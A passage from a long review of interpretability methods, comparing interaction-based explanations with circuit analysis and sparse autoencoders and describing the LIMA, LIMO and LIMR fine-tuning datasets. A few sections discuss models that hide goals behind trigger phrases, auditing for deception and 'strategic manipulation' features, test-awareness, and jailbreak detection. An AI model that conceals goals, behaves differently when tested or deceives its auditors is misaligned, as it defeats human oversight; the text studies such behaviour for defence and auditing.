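The sorting itself also makes removed and new interactions look like noise. A strong interaction can change a lot and still stay above the threshold, while a weak one crosses it after a small disturbance, so weak interactions will be overrepresented among those removed or added. Extraction may add further changes, since Chen and colleagues found an overlap of only 21 percent between two extractions from the same unchanged network. Extracting twice from a language model before any fine-tuning would show how large this problem is. Such random changes can't explain the whole result, however, because they would add and remove about equal numbers of interactions from the start, whereas the models lost many interactions first and gained many later.

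This is good evidence that fine-tuning first simplifies how these models respond to masking. The broader conclusion, that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and rarely teaches reliable new patterns, needs more support. All the models were "Instruct", "Chat" or "it" versions, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions. The experiments therefore can't show what the first round of fine-tuning does to a model that only continues text. They also include no small networks, so they don't test the contrast that the paper was meant to explain.

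The paper reports that the emergence of overfitted interactions is "strongly correlated" with a growing gap between training and test loss, though the main text gives no coefficient. The researchers suggest using interactions to decide when to stop training, and argue that very large fine-tuning datasets may add little. This fits GAIR's interest in small fine-tuning sets, but a model can process far more than 1,000 examples in 1,000 steps. With 16 examples per step, it would process 16,000, more than the whole Dolly dataset contains.

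### How small changes to a prompt affect interactions

If fine-tuning removes unstable interactions, fine-tuned models should react less to trivial changes in a prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* provides some evidence that they do. Ruiyang Qin, Qingzhuo Wang, Tian Wang, Zhihua Wei and Wen Shen, who wrote the paper, work at Tongji University in Shanghai rather than at SJTU. The paper isn't fully independent of Zhang's lab, because Shen co-authored the lab's 2023 proof of sparsity.

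In one example, the researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. The model answered correctly, but it chose chickens when they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt's template. They used the 13 words of the question and the options as input variables and left the template in place. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" only fell from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

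The Tongji researchers tested 50 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They used five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. When changing the template changed the answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign. Another 42.6 to 47.4 percent kept their sign but more than doubled or shrank by more than half. Only 2.7 to 6.8 percent stayed similar. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

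They summarize this instability in a score. If an interaction has effects a and b under two templates, its score is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2),

and the model's score is the average over all interactions that are salient under at least one template. For "lay" and "eggs" this gives about 0.03. For the four-word interaction it gives 2, the maximum, as it does for every change of sign. Model averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. To score 1.27 without changing sign, an interaction would have to grow or shrink about 4.5-fold.

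These averages probably exaggerate how much the models' behaviour changes. The salience threshold was 0.1 on a scale where the strongest effect is 1. An effect that falls from 0.11 to 0.01 scores 1.67, although it has changed by only a tenth of the strongest effect. The extraction may also produce different lists for nearly identical outputs. This would be a bigger problem for a claim about one model than for comparisons between models analysed the same way. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers varied the threshold between 0.05 and 0.20, and models with lower scores also gave more consistent answers.

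Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- Models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions were nearly always more stable than the base models they came from.
- Larger models were more stable than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were more stable than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks. This held even when the two types used similar numbers of parameters per token.
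- Adding worked examples to the prompt made models more stable, and for most models the first example helped most.

The first comparison can't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning, because developers often also use reinforcement learning to turn a base model into a chat model. All four factors mainly stabilized low-order interactions, which were already the most stable, while high-order interactions remained sensitive. The researchers found this surprising, but it is what one would expect if the high-order effects are mostly random error, which better training can't stabilize. They got the same general results with open-ended tasks and with paraphrased instructions.

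### Which interactions do different models share?

In June 2026, Lou and colleagues compared 15 open models on financial texts and Wikipedia articles. For each prompt and pair of models, they added up the two models' ranks for each possible continuation token and chose the token with the best combined rank. They then extracted each model's interactions among ten words and counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign.

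The models shared between 2 and 22 interactions per prediction, on average, while 58 to 78 belonged to only one model of the pair. The shared interactions were usually stronger and involved fewer words. Most of them raised the score of the chosen token, whereas the non-shared effects largely cancelled. To measure similarity, the researchers divided the size of the shared effects' sum by that amount plus the size of the non-shared effects' sum. Among the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, the result was between 61 and 77 percent. (The paper describes this range as "more than 2/3", which is too high for its lower end.)

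Two models can have a similarity of 75 percent and still work in mostly different ways, because non-shared effects with opposite signs cancel out. Suppose the shared effects add up to 3, and the non-shared effects are 5 and −4. The non-shared sum is 1, so the similarity is 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent. Yet the non-shared effects have three times the total strength of the shared ones, and masking a few words could stop them from cancelling.

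Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of patterns. However, the choice of token favours agreement, because it excludes cases where one model gives a word a high probability and the other gives it a low one. Some of the models are also related, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, which represents the DeepSeek family in the comparison, is a LLaMA model that DeepSeek trained further. BERT and RoBERTa had low similarity scores, but their developers trained them to fill in gaps using the words on both sides, not to continue a text. This difference could explain their low scores just as well as their lesser ability does.

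The results show that models from different developers often respond to some of the same short word combinations. Similar training text could explain some of this overlap. A fairer test of convergence would compare unrelated models trained for the same task, including on prompts where they give different answers.

### Recall and reasoning

A model can answer a question from facts it learned in training or from information in the prompt. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, tried to separate the two. They divide a prompt into a premise, such as "Caren works at school as a teacher", and a question, such as "Emily is the colleague of Caren, Emily works as a". The score for the next word with only the question in place is the memorization part. The amount that the premise adds to the score is the reasoning part:

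reasoning = score with premise and question − score with question only.

Comparing each interaction in the same way shows whether the premise strengthens, eliminates or reverses that interaction's effect. But adding any sentence may change some effects, even if the sentence is irrelevant to the answer. In one of the paper's examples, "John likes singing" is added before a statement that John is Tina's father. The researchers call changes from irrelevant sentences "chaotic memorization" and don't count them as reasoning.

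Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University found that premises cancelled almost all the complex memorization effects and added some fairly simple new ones. On this account, context helps a model partly by suppressing wrong guesses. They also report that the models used many incorrect interactions even when their output looked reasonable.

Separating relevant from irrelevant context is useful, but the terms "reasoning" and "memorization" overstate the distinction. In the example about Caren, a model could copy "teacher" from the premise without using the meaning of "colleagues", and the method would count this as reasoning. Conversely, the memorization part can include reasoning. Another of the paper's examples has the premise "John and Mary are married" and the question "James is the son of John. Mary is the mother of". A model could guess "James" from the question alone, and this would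 count as memorization. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that no clear boundary exists in general, because a model also learns its rules of reasoning in training. They measure how a particular premise changes the output.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The lab's most direct attempt to find faults in language models is an audit of their legal judgments. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) examines whether a model that gives the right verdict relies on the right parts of a case. In one case, with names changed, Andy chases someone with an axe, bites him and injures him slightly. Bob hits someone with a shovel and causes a death. The correct judgment for Andy is "Assault".

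Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labeled the phrases in such cases as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. For Andy's verdict, the relevant phrases are "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured", and the irrelevant ones are "morning" and "had an argument". The phrases "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death" are forbidden because they describe what Bob did. An AND interaction counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The effect of an OR interaction is divided equally among its phrases, and only the shares of relevant phrases count as reliable.

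The researchers tested two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, and two legal ones, SaulLM-7B and BAI-Law-13B. They conclude that more than half of the interactions were clearly unreasonable or even incorrect, even though the models produced the right verdicts. They present this as a warning, not as a benchmark for ranking models.

The share of unreliable effects is hard to interpret without knowing what share chance would produce. In the case of Andy and Bob, only four of the ten phrases are relevant, so 60 percent of single-phrase effects would be unreliable if a model chose phrases at random. The share would be 69 percent for pairs joined by AND, because 31 of the 45 possible pairs break the rule, and 94 percent for all possible AND interactions. A model with slightly more than half of its effects classed as unreliable could therefore be better than chance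 at picking out the relevant phrases.

The rule also penalizes some sound reasoning. Suppose "death" makes a murder verdict for Andy more likely, and "with a shovel" cancels this effect because it connects the death with Bob. The model has then attributed the death correctly, but the rule counts the interaction as unreliable. The names Andy and Bob are also not among the ten variables, so they are never masked. The extracted interactions therefore can't show directly whether the model connects each act with the right person.

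Any violent phrase may also make "Assault" more likely relative to all other words, just as a word about physics favours "acceleration". This is a weakness in a system that judges individuals, but it differs from holding Andy responsible for Bob's acts. A more direct test for that error would be to swap the two men's acts and check whether the verdicts swap too. The paper names bias based on a defendant's identity as another common flaw, and one could test for it by changing the identity but not the facts. If the model failed either test, interactions would help to find the phrases that caused the failure.

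### From Go patterns to "communicative learning"

The lab has also tried to use interactions to teach people. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) studies a value network rather than a language model. The network estimates how good a position in the board game Go is for a player, and its input variables are the stones on the board. The usual AND and OR interactions involved so many stones that people could hardly learn from them, so the researchers looked for smaller groups of stones shared by several interactions, which they called shape patterns. With professional players, they examined where the patterns agreed with conventional human understanding and where they conflicted with it.

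This is a practical limit on the lab's claims about conciseness, because even a short list is hard to use if each item is complicated. The researchers hope that players will learn new shapes from the network, but the paper's conclusion reports a comparison with expert opinion, not a measured improvement in anyone's play.

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed that people could also correct a network this way, which they call "communicative learning". A person would inspect the interactions behind an output and adjust the faulty ones, rather than relying only on end-to-end training. In the legal case, a developer might reduce the effect of "with a shovel" on Andy's verdict. Lou and colleagues had a related aim when they compared models. They noted that people calibrate their reasoning by talking to each other, and that language models have no similar way to calibrate their inference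 patterns.

None of these papers demonstrates communicative learning. Zhang and colleagues describe it as something their findings could make possible, but they report no experiment that corrects a model this way. Lou and colleagues say that full calibration of inference patterns is beyond the scope of their study. The training term in the lab's dropout paper comes closest, but it weakened pairwise interactions in general rather than targeting a faulty one.

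Editing an interaction would be harder than finding it. The lab holds that the whole network encodes each interaction, so switching off a particular neuron wouldn't remove one. A developer could instead add a training penalty for the unwanted effect. For an AND effect of two phrases, calculating the penalty takes only four runs of the model per example. But the model might then move the same influence to a neighbouring phrase, from "with a shovel" to "hit", or stop using the words in other cases where they should matter. To demonstrate a successful edit, researchers would have to show that the faulty effect disappears on new cases, that no substitute appears, and that accuracy elsewhere doesn't fall.

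*Reconciling Contradictory Views* says that industry already uses interactions to evaluate models, including trading systems and pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars. Its source is the website of SymTrustAI, a diagnostic platform that one of Lou's co-authors is affiliated with. Such evaluation would be inspection, the easier half of the proposal.

### Larger models and longer answers

Most of the models in these studies are fairly small. The fine-tuned models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the legal audit and the June 2026 comparison had about 14 billion. Only the Tongji study included models of up to 72 billion. Lou and colleagues list the lack of larger models and closed frontier models as a limitation, and attribute it to the compute needed to run so many masked states.

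The lab's researchers also acknowledge that explaining one token may not capture reasoning in several steps. Even when they explain an answer of several tokens, they score each token given the ones before it. Suppose a model solves a problem in ten lines, and the last line follows from the ninth. Masking a word in the question may then hardly change the probability of the last line, even though the question determined the whole calculation. A researcher could treat the earlier lines as input variables as well, but would need a new set of masked runs for each line.

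The legal audit claims that long chains of reasoning are in essence simple interactions between nearby tokens, much like those in a model that ignores word order. In the case of Andy and Bob, the verdict is scored directly after the prompt, before the model can write out any reasoning, so the interactions can't show what such reasoning would have contributed.

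## How do interactions compare with circuit analysis as a tool for AI safety?

An interaction shows which words in a prompt jointly affect an output, but not how the network combines them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how by tracing the computation through the network's internal parts. One of the field's best-known results is about how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

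### The circuit that finds "Mary"

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. A head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its attention weights determine how much comes from each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that 26 of the 144 heads do most of the work in this task. In outline, the circuit has three steps:

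1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record the position of the first occurrence.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads use this record to reduce the attention that name mover heads give to "John".
3. The name mover heads therefore attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The researchers worked backwards from the output, using a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced one head's contribution to a later part of the network with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. If this narrowed the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John", the path mattered. They also checked what the name mover heads do by simulating each one attending to a single name. That name was among the head's top five tokens over 95 percent of the time, compared with under 20 percent for an average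 head.

To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The gap between the two logits was 3.56 in the full model and about 3.10 in the circuit, or 87 percent of the full model's gap. They left the MLPs, the other main component of each layer, in place, so the 26 heads don't make up the whole computation.

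The circuit did worse on a harder test. If it contains everything relevant, knocking out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model should have the same effect. But for some sets of heads, the results differed by up to 3.09, almost the whole original gap. Redundancy makes such failures hard to avoid. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the gap shrank by only 5 percent because other heads compensated.

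### The same sentence as a list of interactions

Consider an invented program that follows the rule behind the circuit. It gives a name one point if the name appears exactly once, and none otherwise. The score to explain is Mary's points minus John's, and the input variables are the three names in the sentence. The AND-OR model from Zhang's lab can describe this program with three effects:

- "Mary" has an effect of 1.
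- The two occurrences of "John" have an OR effect of −1.
- The two occurrences of "John" also have an AND effect of 1.

One "John" makes John a candidate, and a second "John" rules him out. With all three names present, the score is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Masking either "John" lowers the score to 0, because each name then appears only once.

This list correctly identifies the repetition as important. But any network with the same scores on the eight masked sentences could have the same list, whether it used 26 heads or none. The list also can't show whether the network passes on the repeated name or only its position. Wang and colleagues altered these two signals one at a time inside the model and found that position had the greater effect.

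### How faithful is the circuit?

Circuit researchers who remove a head face a difficulty similar to the one masking causes for interactions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the 87 percent figure depends heavily on how it is measured. When they replaced individual connections instead of whole heads, the median rose well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Scores for single prompts also varied widely around the average.

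The replacement value even changes the task. Replacing a head's output with its average over other sentences with names preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Replacing the output with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the heads that supply it.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), a University of Toronto-led group separate from Zhang Quanshi's lab, asked in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* whether circuits also explain a model's mistakes. They compared the original circuit with three that algorithms had found. When they replaced the parts of GPT-2 outside each circuit with average values, the circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. Mistakes often have narrow margins that a small disturbance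 could reverse, but agreement was still lower on mistakes than on correct answers with equally narrow margins.

Heads left out of the original circuit explain many of the GPT-2 mistakes that the circuit fails to reproduce. On 26,000 new prompts, GPT-2 made 225 mistakes, and the original circuit reproduced 14.2 percent of them. Adding 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit raised this to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

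A full list of interactions would reproduce every one of these mistakes by construction. The circuit's failure is more informative, because a circuit implies predictions about prompts that nobody used to find it, and those predictions can be wrong.

### Features, graphs and audits

Single neurons can be as ambiguous as the image filters in Zhang's early work, so many researchers now look for "features" instead. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature, which researchers label by reading the texts that activate it.

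*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE each accounted for 71 percent of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

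The researchers then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. The remaining parts could still learn, so the result doesn't prove that ordinary SAEs find nothing real, but it suggests that the usual scores can't distinguish a good SAE from a poor one. Interactions have the same weakness, since different lists of interactions can match the same outputs.

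SAEs have also disappointed in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier restricted to about 20 SAE features worked on familiar kinds of data but did clearly worse on new ones. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though it still considers SAEs useful for debugging.

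Anthropic's attribution graphs connect features into a map of how a model processes one prompt. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, quotes the company's description of them as a way to "trace the chain of intermediate steps" between a prompt and a response. Anthropic's researchers report on Transformer Circuits Thread, their research site, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they highlight are success cases.

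Anthropic also examines its models' internals when auditing them, and publishes the results in system cards, which report each model's tests. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested, then measured its behaviour in scenarios meant to tempt it to misbehave. Another card reports that Anthropic monitored feature activations to investigate isolated cases of deception by omission. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic used SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These audits are the clearest evidence that a leading developer finds the tools worth using, but Anthropic is reporting on its own models.

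### Practical differences

| | Interactions | Circuits and features |
|---|---|---|
| What they explain | One output on one input and its masked copies | A behaviour across many prompts, or one output in terms of internal features |
| Test of faithfulness | Match with scores on masked inputs, which is guaranteed for the full list | Effect of removing or changing internal parts |
| Internal intervention | None, since researchers change only the input | Researchers can remove, replace or amplify parts |
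| Cost | 1,024 runs for each prompt with ten variables | High at first for each circuit or dictionary, then lower for each new prompt |
| Access | Output probabilities | Parameters and activations |
| Long outputs | Usually one token, or a sum over tokens given the earlier text | Graphs for selected outputs, and monitors that can read every token |

Access matters most to outside auditors. They can compute interactions on a closed model if its developer lets them see output probabilities, but they can't search it for circuits without the developer's cooperation.

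Computing requirements are harder to compare. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE for about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and each covered a single layer of a fairly small model. Once trained, an SAE can process any number of prompts, whereas computing interactions requires a new set of runs for each prompt. Testing a circuit for completeness also becomes exponentially harder as the circuit grows. A full test on 26 heads would involve about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues tested only a sample.

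The main advantage of internal methods is that researchers can test a proposed cause by changing it. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) identified the SAE features that reinforcement learning had strengthened in a small Qwen model trained on mathematics. They then amplified those features in the original model. That model's share of correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, close to the trained model's 17.5 percent. The share of correct answers in any format changed only modestly, so the features mostly controlled formatting. Researchers could have used interaction analysis to link the change to words in the prompt, but not to produce the change.

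### Do interactions transfer where neurons do not?

Zhang and colleagues say that interactions transfer between samples and models, "whereas individual neurons do not exhibit similar transferability". They conclude that interactions may be a more fundamental aspect of what a network represents. They describe how they matched interactions between models but do not describe a comparable procedure for matching neurons.

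Interactions are much easier to match across models than neurons are. The word "Mary" is the same input variable in every model, while the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons together with all their connections leaves the network's outputs and interactions unchanged, but the neurons no longer match by number. A fair comparison would therefore match neurons or features by what they do.

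The evidence on internal parts is mixed, because different models can share a type of head without sharing the whole circuit. The "Mary" circuit includes induction heads, which researchers had already found in other transformers, although these heads serve a partly different purpose here. But when Wang and colleagues took a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that directly affected its output did not attend to either name.

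When SAE features fail to match, the SAE may be the cause. Du and colleagues note that separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so they trained one SAE on activations from all stages of training. They also mention crosscoders, which let researchers compare features between models. Even when two SAEs work equally well, their features may differ; *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

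In the lab's own comparison of 15 language models, most interactions appeared in only one model of each pair, which also limits the claim. Some short word combinations matter in several models, but the lab hasn't shown that neurons or features transfer less well under an equally fair test.

### Is a correct answer reached for bad reasons?

Interactions suit this question because a bad reason is often an irrelevant word that affects the answer. The lab's legal audit looked for such words, though without a chance baseline. Circuit analysis can also expose a shortcut. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 rules out John because his name appears twice, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When they repeated "John" once more instead, the rate was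 0.4 percent.

The researchers concede that people could have found these sentences without the circuit. The interaction list for the invented program suggests the same experiment, because it shows that the program relies on repetition. In both cases, the explanation provides a hypothesis that researchers can test with a simple change to the prompt.

Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find another example. Harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have appeared to detect harm by detecting brackets. Finding this difference helped them clean up the data. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such false clues with similar success using simple methods that don't involve SAEs.

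### Does a model hide a goal?

Suppose a model behaves well unless a certain phrase appears in its prompt. If an auditor's prompt lacks the phrase, so does every masked copy, because masking only removes words. The model then gives the same outputs as a harmless one on every copy, so its interactions are identical too. If the prompt does contain the phrase, interactions could help find it. The lab's studies of language models provide no direct evidence on hidden goals.

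Internal methods could in principle distinguish the two models, because the models' internal computations differ. Anthropic's researchers say their attribution graphs can sometimes reveal concerning reasoning that isn't clear from a model's responses. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the company's methods, lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among the features Anthropic's researchers found in Claude Mythos Preview. Such a feature might also be active when the model reads or writes about a manipulative character, so auditors need to look at the context and test what happens when they change the feature.

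A result that shows no problems is also hard to interpret. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, the SAEs mostly missed rare features, and a feature for a concealed goal could be rare in ordinary text.

The probes that accurately detected harmful requests were trained on labelled examples, but nobody has reliable labels for the real goals of advanced models. Researchers can plant a goal in a model and test whether an auditor finds it. Smith and colleagues intend to study such deliberately deceptive models. Success would be useful evidence, though a goal that arose by itself in training might take a different form.

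### Will a fix hold on new inputs?

A fix aimed at one circuit works only where the model uses that circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides a controlled example. The model had to copy its answer from the prompt after one cue and recall it from training after another, with only one token differing between the two kinds of prompt. Circuits found under one cue worked almost perfectly on other prompts with the same cue, but under the other cue they produced the right answer only about 58 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent.

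Circuits for natural-language tasks vary in how well they work on altered inputs. The circuit in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which controls grammatical agreement, worked about as well on most altered sentences as on the originals, but not on those with an adverb added after the object. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) identifies seven pairs of task variants where neither variant's circuit worked properly on the other. Most involved indirect objects or keeping track of which property belongs to which thing. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that circuits for the "Mary" task fall into groups according to the prompt's format.

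A developer who tried to stop GPT-2 from copying names by removing its name mover heads would achieve very little, because backup heads would do the copying instead. The developer would have to test the repaired model on many kinds of prompts before relying on such a fix.

Interactions could help check a fix made by other means, though they don't provide one. Measuring an AND effect between two phrases takes little compute, so a developer could test whether the effect returns in new prompts that contain the same phrases.

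### Combining the two

A researcher could first use interactions to find the words behind a bad output, then replace those words in path-patching experiments to find the attention heads that carry their effect. They could then knock out these heads and recompute the interactions. If the faulty interaction disappeared and no other took its place, the researcher would have linked a cause in the input to a mechanism inside the model.

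This experiment would also test the lab's view that the entire network encodes each interaction. In GPT-2, 26 heads account for most of the preference for "Mary", so the joint effect of the two occurrences of "John" may depend largely on a few identifiable parts. The backup heads are some evidence for the lab's view, since they can preserve an effect when the usual heads are removed. In HarsanyiNet, the network that Chen and colleagues built from interactions, the two kinds of explanation coincide, and switching off a unit removes a known effect.

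Researchers can also apply the interaction formulas to attention heads. ProxySPEX, the Berkeley group's faster method, needs only a score for each on-off pattern, so it could be used with heads switched on and off instead of words. The name mover heads and their backups would probably have a strong OR interaction, because the score stays high if either group is working. Knocking out one head at a time can miss this redundancy.

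## How were the less-is-more datasets built, and what did they achieve?

GAIR changes a model's behaviour mainly by choosing what data to train it on. Three of its 2025 datasets are very small, with 800 examples in LIMO, 1,389 in LIMR and 78 in LIMI. The names follow an earlier project, LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment".

### LIMA: a thousand hand-picked answers

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) came mostly from researchers at Meta AI and was not a GAIR project. Its first author is Chunting Zhou, not the Zhou of Zhang's lab. Liu Pengfei, the second author, is listed under Carnegie Mellon. His name and Chunting Zhou's both have an asterisk, which usually means that the two authors contributed equally.

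The researchers collected 1,000 varied prompts with good answers in one helpful style. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. On Stack Exchange, they chose highly rated questions whose top answer had a score of at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or long, used "I" or "my", or referred to other answers.

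They then fine-tuned a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on these examples, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 percent of its comparisons with LIMA. LIMA did better than the same LLaMa model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset.

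The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. One group wrote prompts for training and another for testing, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge "significant contact" between the groups. The test prompts may therefore resemble the training data more than a stranger's questions would.

LIMA explains the result with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. In experiments with a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, while more examples of the same kind made little difference.

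LIMA was weaker on safety. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with harmful or toxic requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to answer unsafely when the intent was implicit, and recognizing implicit intent is hard to treat as a matter of format.

### LIMO: hard problems and long solutions

*LIMO* (2025), by Yixin Ye and colleagues at GAIR, applies the idea to competition mathematics. The first version, from February 2025, used 817 examples. The scores below come from the July 2025 revision, which used 800. The researchers built the revised dataset as follows:

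1. They had a model attempt each candidate problem 32 times and kept the problems that it solved in only one to three attempts. This left 2,125 problems, all very hard for the model but not impossible.
2. They collected solutions from three reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), an outside review, lists these as DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on R1's output, and QwQ-32B.
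3. They scored each solution by its length and by how often certain keywords occurred, and kept the best one for each problem.
4. They ranked the 2,125 problems by the score of their best solution and took the top 800.

They then used ordinary SFT to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 800 solutions.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the scoring formula was useful even though it doesn't measure how clear or elegant an argument is. They took 500 problems with several correct solutions each, sorted the solutions into five levels by score, and trained a separate model on each level. Models trained on higher-scoring solutions did better. The benefit could come from length itself, because a model trained on longer solutions learns to write more before it answers, which gives it more computation for each problem.

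The two main tests were AIME24, the 30 problems from a difficult 2024 American high-school contest, and MATH500, 500 easier competition problems. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on AIME24 from 16.5 to 63.3 percent, or from about five problems to about 19, and on MATH500 from 79.4 to 95.6 percent.

These are large gains, but the abstract makes them look larger by comparing LIMO with earlier fine-tuned models that scored 6.5 percent on AIME24 and 59.2 percent on MATH500, both lower than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored before any of this training. The abstract's "45.8% absolute improvement" across benchmarks is also a comparison with a weaker model, one fine-tuned on 100,000 examples from the NuminaMath collection. That model averaged 32.3 percent, and LIMO averaged 78.1 percent. The starting model averaged 49.9 percent, so training on LIMO improved it by 28.2 points.

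OpenThoughts, a dataset of 114,000 examples, is a stronger comparison because training on it did improve the model, to an average of 58.3 percent. LIMO's average was almost 20 points higher, which suggests that careful selection can matter more than size. The two datasets contain different problems and solutions, so the comparison can't show which part of the selection caused the gap.

### The LIMO hypothesis

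*LIMO* proposes that a few examples can bring out sophisticated reasoning under two conditions:

- The model already has thorough knowledge of the subject from pretraining.
- The examples work as "cognitive templates", which show the model how to put that knowledge to use in a long chain of steps.

On this view, the difficulty of the task doesn't determine how many examples are needed. LIMO extends LIMA's hypothesis from the style of an answer to the ability to solve hard problems.

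The researchers tested the first condition by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same data. It has the same architecture as Qwen2.5, but its developers pretrained it on poorer mathematical text and code. It scored only 9.2 percent on AIME24 and about 65 percent on MATH500. Model size also mattered, since after the same training a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 2.5 percent on AIME24 and one with 72 billion scored 68.3 percent.

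For the second condition, they compared sets of 500 problems at three levels of difficulty, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Changing only the problems raised the AIME24 score by 16 points, to 51.5 percent. The hardest set consisted of other AIME problems, so some of this gain may come from practice with the contest's style. But the model trained on that set also scored 91.2 percent on MATH500, whose problems come from a different source, so harder problems seem to help more generally.

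The first condition is hard to test strictly because nobody has an independent measure of how complete a model's knowledge is. Researchers can conclude that the model had the knowledge if 800 examples work and lacked it if the examples fail. Either result fits the hypothesis unless they estimate the model's knowledge beforehand.

"Less is more" is also not literally true of LIMO's own data. Training on the top 2,000 problems instead of 800 raised the AIME24 score to 69.6 percent, though the MATH500 score barely changed.

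### LIMR: problems that the model learns at the right pace

*LIMR* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Its dataset contains problems and final answers but no worked solutions, because the model writes its own. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct, −0.5 if it is wrong but properly formatted, and −1 if the format is wrong.

Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 problems from the MATH dataset for several epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded the reward for each problem in each epoch. Rewards for some problems stayed near zero, others quickly became high, and others rose gradually. The researchers reasoned that the most useful problems are those whose rewards rise in step with the model's average reward.

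If r(i, k) is the reward for problem i in epoch k, and r̄(k) is the average reward for all problems in that epoch, the alignment score of the problem is

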